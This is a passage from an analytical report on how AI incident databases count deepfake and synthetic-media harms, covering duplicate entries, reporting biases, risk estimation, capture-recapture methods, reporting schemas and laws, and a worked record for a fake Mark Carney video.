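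Even this procedure may leave some general articles in the total. The models were told not to merge trend pieces with particular events, but they were not told to delete them. An article about a surge in deepfakes that mentions real victims could survive as a separate incident. The models also had to keep records apart when in doubt, because a wrong match removes an incident while a missed match only leaves a duplicate. This rule is sensible for a catalogue, but it tends to make the total too high.

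### One scam or sixty

Fraud with synthetic media is also hard to count consistently. Suppose a gang advertises a fake trading platform with 60 videos, one for each combination of 12 celebrities' faces and five languages, and 300 people lose money. A database could record this as one campaign, 12 impersonations, 60 videos or 300 thefts. Each choice is reasonable, but a database that counts campaigns cannot be compared with one that counts videos.

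*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes the database's partial solution, a category called "variant" for incidents that have the same causes as a known one, do similar harm and involve the same AI system. The other 59 versions could be variants of the first, but editors would have to know that the same system made them, and scammers rarely reveal what they use. Allmendinger and colleagues' data include 3,828 incidents of malicious use, and the records for 1,706 of them do not name any organisation that provided or deployed the AI.

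How much an entry covers often depends on how journalists reported the story. The AI Incident Database has an entry for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, because enough reports covered it. Another entry covers Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine, a campaign with no clear beginning or end. If reporters had mentioned the Zelenska deepfake only in passing, in articles about Russian disinformation, it might have had no entry of its own.

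The number of people harmed can vary enormously from one incident database entry to another. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to find entries about Americans who lost money to investment scams involving deepfakes and to estimate how many victims each entry covered.

| Year | Matching entries | Lowest estimate of victims | Highest estimate of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13 | 13 | 1,101 |
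| 2025 | 21 | 23 | 970,166 |

The number of entries rose by about 60%, while the high estimate of victims rose 881-fold. The low estimates assume little more than one victim per entry. The high estimate for 2025 probably comes from one or two entries about very large groups. The same thing happened in the researchers' study of chatbots, where two general entries accounted for nearly all of the apparent increase. The model normally had only an entry's title, description and named parties to work from, so its estimates were often guesses. Neither column is a usable estimate of victims, but the gap between them shows that a count of entries is a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

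### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database. The table applies these filters to the fake nude pictures of girls at Westfield High School and the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift.

| Filter | What has to happen | Westfield | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | The school learned of the pictures in October 2023, months after a boy allegedly made them | Millions of people saw one post within a day |
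| Attribution | Someone recognises the role of AI | Pupils said a classmate had used an AI app, but police recovered no pictures | News reports described the images as AI-generated |
| Recording | A record survives | The school's message to parents and the police inquiry left a record, though the pictures may be gone | Copies spread to other accounts |
| Disclosure | Someone reports it | Francesca Mani and her mother spoke publicly | The posts were already public |
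| Capture | The database picks up the report | It became Incident 597 in the AI Incident Database | Contributors had plenty of articles to choose from |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | It fits a general database but not one about politics | It fits a general database, but the political one excludes highly inflammatory sexual content |

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses articles in the database to reconstruct what followed disclosure in the Westfield case. A parent wrote to other parents urging them to demand a better response. Mani started a website and a charity, and she and her mother met lawmakers in Washington. If every family had kept quiet, as many victims of image abuse do, the girls would have suffered much the same harm, but no database would have recorded it.

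Differences in the chance of passing each filter multiply. Suppose a school case has a 50% chance of passing each of the six filters and a celebrity case has a 95% chance. Then about 1.6% of school cases (0.5⁶) would enter the database, compared with 74% of celebrity cases (0.95⁶). In a year with 1,000 school cases and 20 celebrity cases, the database would list about 16 school cases and 15 celebrity cases, and a reader might conclude that the two were equally common.

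The real gap may be larger than in this example. Thorn's survey implies that about 800,000 American teenagers have been victims of deepfake nudes, while the AI Incident Database has 1,460 entries for AI harm of every kind. Mengesha and colleagues accept that databases cannot measure a harm this common and recommend surveys instead. They also report that in 2025 the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million, while the database had 21 matching entries. The comparison is rough, because one entry can cover many victims and some of the complaints may not have involved synthetic media.

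### What the news selects

All three databases depend mainly on journalists, who prefer some stories to others. According to Mengesha and colleagues, events are most likely to enter a database if they are sudden, dramatic and new, obviously involve AI, and happen to English-speaking victims with the means to make themselves heard. A fake that ruins a teacher's reputation in a small town where few people speak English has little chance of being recorded. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) adds that databases may over-represent deepfake impersonations, because they are sensational and easy for the public to understand.

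The preference for novelty can also hide a trend. The first cases of pupils making fake nudes of classmates received international news coverage, but later cases may not be reported even locally. The number of database entries could then stay level or fall while the number of cases rose.

Harm that builds up slowly is even less likely to appear, because most entries must be tied to an event. The liar's dividend, for example, has no date and often no identifiable victim. The political database comes closest to covering it, because its coders record whether each item was fake or authentic. It could include a genuine recording that a politician dismissed as a deepfake, if a news report brought it to the coders' attention.

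Databases also record harm late. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between the date when harm began and the date under which a database listed the incident, where both were available. For a quarter of these incidents, the gap was more than 485 days. These figures cover AI incidents in general, but the Westfield pictures followed the same pattern, with the harm beginning in the summer and the reports coming in the autumn. A chart based on listing dates would put some harm in the wrong year.

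Searching both general databases would not find many of the missing cases, because their sources probably overlap substantially, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

### Why the number of reports does not measure attention

Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which had 4,743 reports in total and between 1 and 58 each. They decided not to treat the number of reports as a measure of public attention, because a single prolific contributor had often submitted many of an incident's reports. One such contributor said they stopped searching for articles when new ones added nothing of interest or when they ran out of time.

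A few people therefore have a great deal of influence over these numbers. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 submissions, an average of 40 each, but most contributors submit one report and a handful submit hundreds. The most active are current or former editors of the database. An incident with 30 reports may have had wide coverage, or an editor may have had the interest and time to add them. Counting the articles in a news archive would measure media attention better, though it would still not show how many people saw the fake.

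Other fields can also mislead. The database's editors began to label some reports as "responses", meaning public statements by the organisations that allegedly made or deployed the AI. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the 163 reports with this label did not fit the definition. The Westfield entry has 21 reports with the label, but they mostly record the reactions of parents, the school, the police and lawmakers. Anyone who used the label to measure how often AI companies respond publicly to alleged harm would get a figure that is far too high.

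### What the databases are good for

A single well-documented entry is enough to prove that a kind of harm can happen, and its details often show how. In one case cited by Richards and colleagues, scammers allegedly used manipulated pictures and fake accounts to convince a French interior decorator that she was in a relationship with Brad Pitt. Over 18 months she reportedly divorced her husband and sent the scammers $850,000. The pictures were part of a long deception aimed at one person, which a campaign about spotting fakes in a news feed would not have addressed.

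Many entries together can reveal patterns that surveys would struggle to find. Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents involving generative AI and identified malicious use in 198. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as those whose faces appeared in the fakes. Where reports identified the tool behind fake nude images, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. Teenagers surveyed about being victims would seldom know what kind of model was used.

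The patterns Li and colleagues found are more reliable than their percentages. When reports did not establish whether anyone had come to harm, they coded the worst plausible outcome, so their figures mix realised and potential harm. They also left out the OECD's monitor because it selects incidents automatically and defines them more broadly. Including it might have changed the proportions considerably.

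Mengesha and colleagues also use the number of recorded cases as a minimum for the true total. This works once someone has removed duplicates and general articles and checked that the allegations are sound. The minimum can be very low, as when 77 entries yielded three cases. It becomes more informative as reporting improves, and correcting for the missing cases requires evidence from outside the databases.

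Finding no incidents in a database is weak evidence that none occurred. A bank that has lost money to a fake face in an identity check may know exactly what happened and have good reason not to disclose it, so a country may have no entries for this kind of fraud even if it has occurred there.

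## Recording incidents so that risk can be estimated

A database could describe every incident it lists accurately and still give a poor idea of how much harm fakes do in a year. An insurer or a regulator who wants that figure has to estimate two things:

risk = incidents per year × average severity of an incident

If 100 frauds happen in a year and cost $20,000 each on average, the risk is $2 million a year. Incomplete records can distort both the number of frauds and their average cost.

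### Rate

The number of recorded incidents is the true number multiplied by the share that gets reported and recorded. Suppose 1,000 deepfake frauds happen every year. If victims report 10% of them one year and 20% the next, the recorded number doubles from 100 to 200, even though the number of frauds has not changed.

Something like this happened in American aviation, where airports and airlines can voluntarily report collisions between aircraft and wildlife, mostly birds. According to the trade publication AIN (2015), reported strikes rose from 1,851 in 1990 to 11,399 in 2013. In *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1* (2009), Richard Dolbeer notes that earlier studies, mostly of 1990s data, estimated that about 20% of strikes were reported. Dolbeer estimated 39% for passenger airports in 2004–2008. Reported strikes per 100,000 aircraft movements at these airports were about 3.2 times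 as high in that period as in 1990–1994. Better reporting could account for a doubling of the reported rate. The rest may reflect growing bird populations, or a reporting share below 20% in the early 1990s.

Strikes that damaged the aircraft rose much less, from 340 in 1990 to 605 in 2013, with a peak of 764 in 2000. Crews and mechanics are presumably less likely to ignore damage than a smear on the nose cone, so the count of damaging strikes is probably a better guide to the trend. The equivalent for synthetic media would be to track only incidents above a fixed level of harm, such as frauds over $1 million, though a bank may hide a large loss, which an airline can't do with a broken engine.

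Damaging strikes also fell from 18% of all reports to 5%. Better reporting mostly adds minor cases, which raises the count and lowers the average severity, so the two errors partly cancel out in the total. If a database has 100 frauds averaging $50,000 and then gains 100 averaging $1,000, the count doubles and the average drops to $25,500, but the total rises only from $5 million to $5.1 million.

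Dolbeer estimated what share of wildlife strikes at airports are reported. He took 27 airports with well-established wildlife programmes, assumed that their reported strike rate was the true rate everywhere, and compared all passenger airports with it. Researchers could use the same method for fake nudes in schools by monitoring a few dozen schools closely and comparing the rest with them. The method assumes that the monitored places are typical, and they may not be. An airport may have a good wildlife programme because it has a lot of birds, which would make reporting elsewhere look worse than it is.

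Judging whether a technology is becoming more dangerous also requires a denominator. In Mengesha and colleagues' example of self-driving vehicles, recorded crashes and other incidents in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage more than tripled, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. For deepfake investment scams, the denominator would be all attempts, including failed ones, which nobody records. Mengesha and colleagues therefore decline to say whether such scams are becoming more or less harmful per attempt.

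### Severity

Suppose a database lists 100 frauds, of which 99 cost $10,000 each and one cost $25 million, about the size of the Arup fraud. The total is $25.99 million, so the mean is $259,900, while the median is $10,000. The median describes the typical case, but multiplying it by 100 gives $1 million, about 4% of the real total. Estimating risk requires the mean, which here depends almost entirely on one case.

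If the database misses that case, the mean falls to $10,000. Even when the records are complete, losses can vary widely by chance. If frauds of $25 million happen at random once a year on average, about 37% of years will have none and 26% will have two or more. Recorded losses could then fall from $26 million to $1 million, or rise to $51 million, with no change in the underlying risk. Pooling ten years of data would give a steadier estimate, but criminals' methods may change too quickly for a ten-year average to reflect current risk. A simpler precaution is to publish the total with and without the largest case.

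Deaths at sea are also very unequally distributed across incidents. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) analysed 1,562 recorded incidents from 2014 to 2025 in which migrants died or went missing. The average was 16.5 victims per incident, but 35% of incidents had only one victim, and a single shipwreck in April 2015 accounted for 1,022 of the 25,712 recorded victims.

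They estimate that the true totals were between 2,170 and 2,952 incidents and between 31,922 and 41,413 victims. At the midpoints of these ranges, the unrecorded incidents averaged about 11 victims each. Larger shipwrecks are more likely to leave a record, so multiplying the estimated number of incidents by the recorded average of 16.5 victims per incident would overstate the deaths.

Unreported fraud raises the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, suggesting that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. If the same share of victims of AI-related investment fraud complained to the FBI, the 4,400 complaints it received in 2025 would represent about 92,000 victims. It would be wrong to multiply the $632 million in reported losses by the same factor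 of 21, to get about $13 billion, because the reported cases averaged about $144,000 and people who lost much less probably had less reason to complain.

### Estimating what two lists missed

Researchers can estimate the number of missing cases by comparing two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count infections. Suppose that one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 appear on both. The second list caught 60 of the first list's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it caught 30% of all incidents, its 150 entries imply a total of:

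200 × 150 / 60 = 500

The two lists contain 290 different incidents between them, so about 210 are missing from both. The first list covers 40% of the estimated total. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* used the method this way to estimate what share of infections the country's system detected. It used a version of the formula that corrects for small samples, which gives a total of 497 incidents in this example. Chance alone leaves a range of roughly 417 to 576.

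*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* gives four conditions for the estimate to be adequate. Researchers must clearly define the population they are counting and reliably match cases across the two lists. The lists must be independent of each other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. Public databases of synthetic media would have difficulty meeting any of these conditions.

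The lack of independence is the most serious problem, because the main AI incident databases rely heavily on the same news reports. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen and newspapers cover 250 of them. One database finds 200 of the 250 and another finds 150. If their searches of the newspapers are independent, about 120 incidents will be on both lists, and the estimate is 200 × 150 / 120 = 250, which is only the number of incidents that made the news. The overlap gives no information about the other 750, because they could not appear on either list.

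The estimate is also too low when some incidents are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose that two independent lists each catch 90% of 100 celebrity cases but only 5% of 900 school cases. Each list has 135 incidents, and about 83 are on both, so the formula gives about 220 incidents instead of 1,000. Matching errors can make the estimate too high. If researchers fail to recognise ten of the 60 shared incidents in the first example, because one list describes a campaign and the other a single video from it, the estimate rises from 500 to 600.

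In *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, Tassi, le Meur and colleagues (2023) warn that dependence between sources can make such estimates too low, and recommend using at least three sources. Zens and Sigman used four lists, which they made by grouping the sources recorded for each incident in their database into international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Their model allows for dependence between lists, as when a newspaper repeats a coastguard statement, and for larger incidents being easier to detect.

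A single database of synthetic media could support the same analysis if its editors recorded every kind of source in which each case appeared. The most useful sources would be ones that cases reach in different ways, such as police reports, platform complaints, victim helplines and newspapers. Even four lists would miss any kind of case that never reaches them, such as an image that a teenager deletes without telling anyone, and only surveys could help count those.

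### What existing schemes record

The OECD has published the most widely endorsed template for reporting AI incidents. Its staff collected 88 possible fields from four existing schemes and reduced them to 29 (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). Seven are mandatory: the title, a description, the AI system's role, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

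The date and country of the incident are optional, so a valid report might not contain enough information to calculate a yearly rate. The amount of harm is also optional, though the options include economic losses, deaths, injuries and the number of people affected, which are the right quantities for estimating severity. The mandatory severity field has five main levels, from "hazard" to "disaster", which, like MIT's severity scores, can't be averaged.

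None of the 29 fields covers views, copies or time to removal. The field for "breadth of deployment" describes how widely an organisation uses an AI system, not how far something the system produced has spread. Several other fields concern the system's training data, licence or autonomy, which are unlikely to be known when the only evidence is a video from an anonymous account.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, propose 30 fields, including the date, the severity, the causes and eight separate types of harm, such as psychological and reputational. This schema, too, has no field for spread, which is understandable because its severity levels are meant for failures such as telephone outages. They would withhold four fields from the public, including the news sources where the submitter learned of the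 incident. The public would still see a link to an article, but would find it harder to tell whether two databases had found a case independently.

Laws that require reports of AI incidents would rarely apply to a viral fake. The EU's AI Act places the duty mainly on providers of "high-risk" systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models. The duty covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A sexual deepfake might count as a breach of such a law, but the company whose model made the image may never learn what the user did with it. Mengesha and colleagues add that the authorities receiving these reports have no duty to combine or publish them.

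California's SB 53 covers only developers of the most advanced models and has much higher thresholds. One is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and another is property damage above $1 billion (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). The €95 million Fideuram fraud would be far too small. China's rules come closest to covering a viral fake. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, report that a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to tell the government about "illegal content". Because the duty depends on illegality, it would produce a count of banned material, including material that harmed nobody.

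Gomez and colleagues also criticise laws that assess one incident at a time. They used ten cases to test the criteria for deciding when an incident needs wider attention. One case was the sexual images that Grok made, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. One image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point scale of severity, so a law that assesses each image separately would miss all of them. The EU's rules for financial firms avoid this by requiring them to add up computer failures that share a root cause.

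For continuous harm, Gomez and colleagues recommend monitoring its level and raising an alarm when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Fake nudes in schools may already be common enough for this approach, which would rely more on repeated surveys than on incident reports.

### A record for synthetic media

A more useful record could keep the OECD's basic fields, make the date mandatory, and add the ten fields below. The last column shows whether a field has a basis in published work. "Inference" marks a field that is in none of these schemes but follows from the measurement problems.

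| Field | What to enter | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Linked copies | Each known copy under one incident, with retellings listed separately | Grouping related incidents: Gomez and colleagues. Listing copies: inference |
| Views | Count for each platform, with the date and the platform's definition | View counts: the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. Date and definition: inference |
| Belief or action | Comments, surveys, bank transfers, police reports | Cunliffe-Jones's harm model |
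| People depicted | Number, whether adults or children, whether public figures | Number of people affected: Perset and colleagues. The rest: inference |
| Losses | Amount before and after recovery, and number of victims | Economic losses: Perset and colleagues. Recovery: inference |
| Time to removal | Dates of posting, first complaint and removal, for each copy | Inference |
| How the case was found | Every kind of source that knew of it, and which ones relied on another | Adapted from Zens and Sigman |
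| Realised or potential harm | One or the other, with the evidence | Perset and colleagues |
| Confidence | Separate ratings for AI use, spread and cause of harm | AI's role: Gomez and colleagues. The rest: inference |
| Updates | Each change with its date, keeping the old value | Inference |

Linking the copies keeps a database from counting one fake eighteen times when eighteen accounts post it. It also lets researchers count videos or accounts from the same records if they prefer. Retellings go in a separate list because they contain no synthetic media.

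Each view count needs a date and a definition because counts keep growing and platforms change their rules, as YouTube did in August 2026.

The field for belief or action should distinguish "looked and found nothing" from "did not look". Losses need the same distinction, because the average loss can't be calculated if a blank might mean either zero or unknown. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to American investors, and could not tell whether an undisclosed incident had cost the company nothing or had a cost it did not disclose.

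For sexual images, the main unit is the person depicted. Whether that person is an adult, a child or a public figure affects both the likely harm and the chance that a newspaper will notice. Measuring time to removal requires a removal date for each copy, since copies often stay online after the original is removed.

Estimates from overlapping lists depend on the field that records how each case was found. Zens and Sigman warn that a missing source label doesn't prove that the source missed the event, since the database's staff may have stopped looking once they had one good report. Editors should therefore record which kinds of source they checked.

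Recording realised harm separately from potential harm keeps predicted losses out of the totals for actual losses. Each record needs separate confidence ratings for whether the video is fake and whether it hurt anyone, because the evidence for the first can be conclusive while the evidence for the second is weak. Keeping the old values when updating a record lets researchers tell whether a total rose because of new incidents or revisions to old ones.

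### The Carney video as a record

Filling in the record for the Carney video shows how much remains unknown even about a fake that several organisations investigated.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Linked copies | TikTok original (removed), four other TikTok versions, 18 X posts, at least one copy on Meta's platforms. Retellings: at least two |
| Views | TikTok original: over 2 million, or over 3 million in one day. X: about 2.4 million and 1.5 million for two posts, 16 others not reported. Meta: nearly 19,000 for one copy. Dates of the counts not stated. X counts displays of a post; TikTok publishes no definition |
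| Belief or action | Comments suggest that some viewers believed it. No resulting act reported |
| People depicted | One adult, a prime minister |
| Losses | None reported; unknown whether anyone looked |
| Time to removal | Original: about eight days at most, or two if first posted on 3 May. Four TikTok versions still up when DFRLab investigated |
| How the case was found | Journalists and fact-checkers. No sign of a check of police, platform or government records |
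| Realised or potential harm | Potential: confusion about the law, distrust of the government |
| Confidence | AI use: high. Spread: moderate. Date of first posting: low. Any effect on the election: very low |
| Updates | Conflicting dates of first posting, not resolved |

Sources disagree about when the video was first posted. DFRLab says it gained traction the day before the election of 28 April 2025. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact found no TikTok version earlier than 3 May. That version also credited the company Fish Audio for the sound and carried an AI label, so it may be the same post. If it was the original, nobody saw the video before voting, so it had no effect on the election. An archived copy showing the upload date could settle the matter, but a database entry with a single date would hide the disagreement.

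The date also determines the time to removal. The original post and its account appeared to be gone by 5 May, according to Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Capture Canada's Carney Authentic Speech About Banning Cars* (2025). That is about eight days after DFRLab's date but only two days after PolitiFact's.

The retellings are hard to count. PolitiFact describes one from 4 May with more than 1 million views, which could be a third video or the less-viewed of the two that DFRLab found, counted earlier. If editors had recorded each video's URL, they would know whether to add its views to the total.

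Lead Stories quotes the fake Carney as saying that vehicles made before 2000 would be phased off the roads from 1 June, and that drivers with illegal window tints had 14 days to replace them. Anyone who believed this had a reason to act quickly. Provincial licensing offices may have a record of worried calls, and sales sites may show whether more people than usual tried to sell old cars that May. Nobody seems to have checked either. The claim would have become harder to believe once June began and old cars were still legal, so most of any harm probably happened within a few weeks.

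In a yearly estimate, this record would add one potentially harmful incident and no realised losses. It would also be of limited use for estimating how many incidents went unrecorded, because all its known sources are news organisations or fact-checkers, which often learn of fakes from one another.

### Objections to recording this much

The most serious objection is that a detailed record can harm the people it describes. If a public entry records that a boy made fake nudes of seven girls in one year group of a named school, other pupils may be able to identify the girls even without their names. Agarwal and Nene's schema would hide the submitter's identity but leave the field for affected parties public. For sexual images, it would be safer to publish the number of victims, a broad region and the year, and keep the rest confidential. Privacy also affects data quality. In *Advancing Trustworthy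 AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), Agarwal and Nene argue that fear of data breaches may discourage people from reporting at all.

Removing identifying details makes it harder to match cases across lists, and every missed match raises the estimate of the total. A body such as a national statistics office could hold the details, match the cases and publish only how many appear on each list and how many appear on more than one. This works only if victims' organisations and the police trust that body enough to share their records.

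Companies have a different reason for secrecy, which is that they may fear fines. Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, note that a system for learning from incidents works badly if reporters have this fear. They found that systems rarely combine learning with punishment, and suggest building a separate system for each. For example, a bank that lost money to a cloned voice might report the loss to a confidential system that gives researchers only totals. The bank would still have the same legal duties to regulators.

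The time required is a weaker objection, because a database doesn't need a full record of every incident. If a full record takes two hours, 1,000 incidents would take 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Editors could instead note the date, type and rough loss of every case, then complete full records for all the largest cases and a random tenth of the rest. If ten of the 1,000 were large frauds, they would need about 109 full records, which would take 218 hours. They would count each small case in the sample ten times when estimating the total loss. This loses little accuracy because small losses differ from one another by small amounts, and the few large losses that make up most of the total are all included.

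Experience in aviation suggests that the quality of a voluntary reporting system depends on someone checking and supplementing the reports. Since 1995 the US government has employed wildlife specialists to correct every strike report and add strikes from other sources without duplicating any. Dolbeer concluded in 2009 that reporting did not need to be compulsory, because the 39% of strikes being reported was enough to follow national trends. Avionics Today (2015) reports that the share later reached 47%, but Wei and Heim cite a 2015 study by Dolbeer as putting it at 91% for commercial aircraft. Fakes may need some compulsory reporting because no organisation is as well placed to count them, or has as much reason to, as airports are with strikes. Platforms come closest, but a high count could embarrass them.

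A public entry with a link could bring a fake video with 500 views a larger audience than it ever had, and an entry on a successful fraud could show others how to commit the next one. Editors can reduce these risks by describing the false claim in words, keeping the file and its addresses in a restricted archive, and delaying publication until the fake has stopped spreading. However, outsiders then can't check the entry without permission. An open record of the Carney video would have added almost nothing to its audience, because the video had already drawn millions of views and several public fact-checks. No benefit to research would justify linking to a sexual image of a private person.
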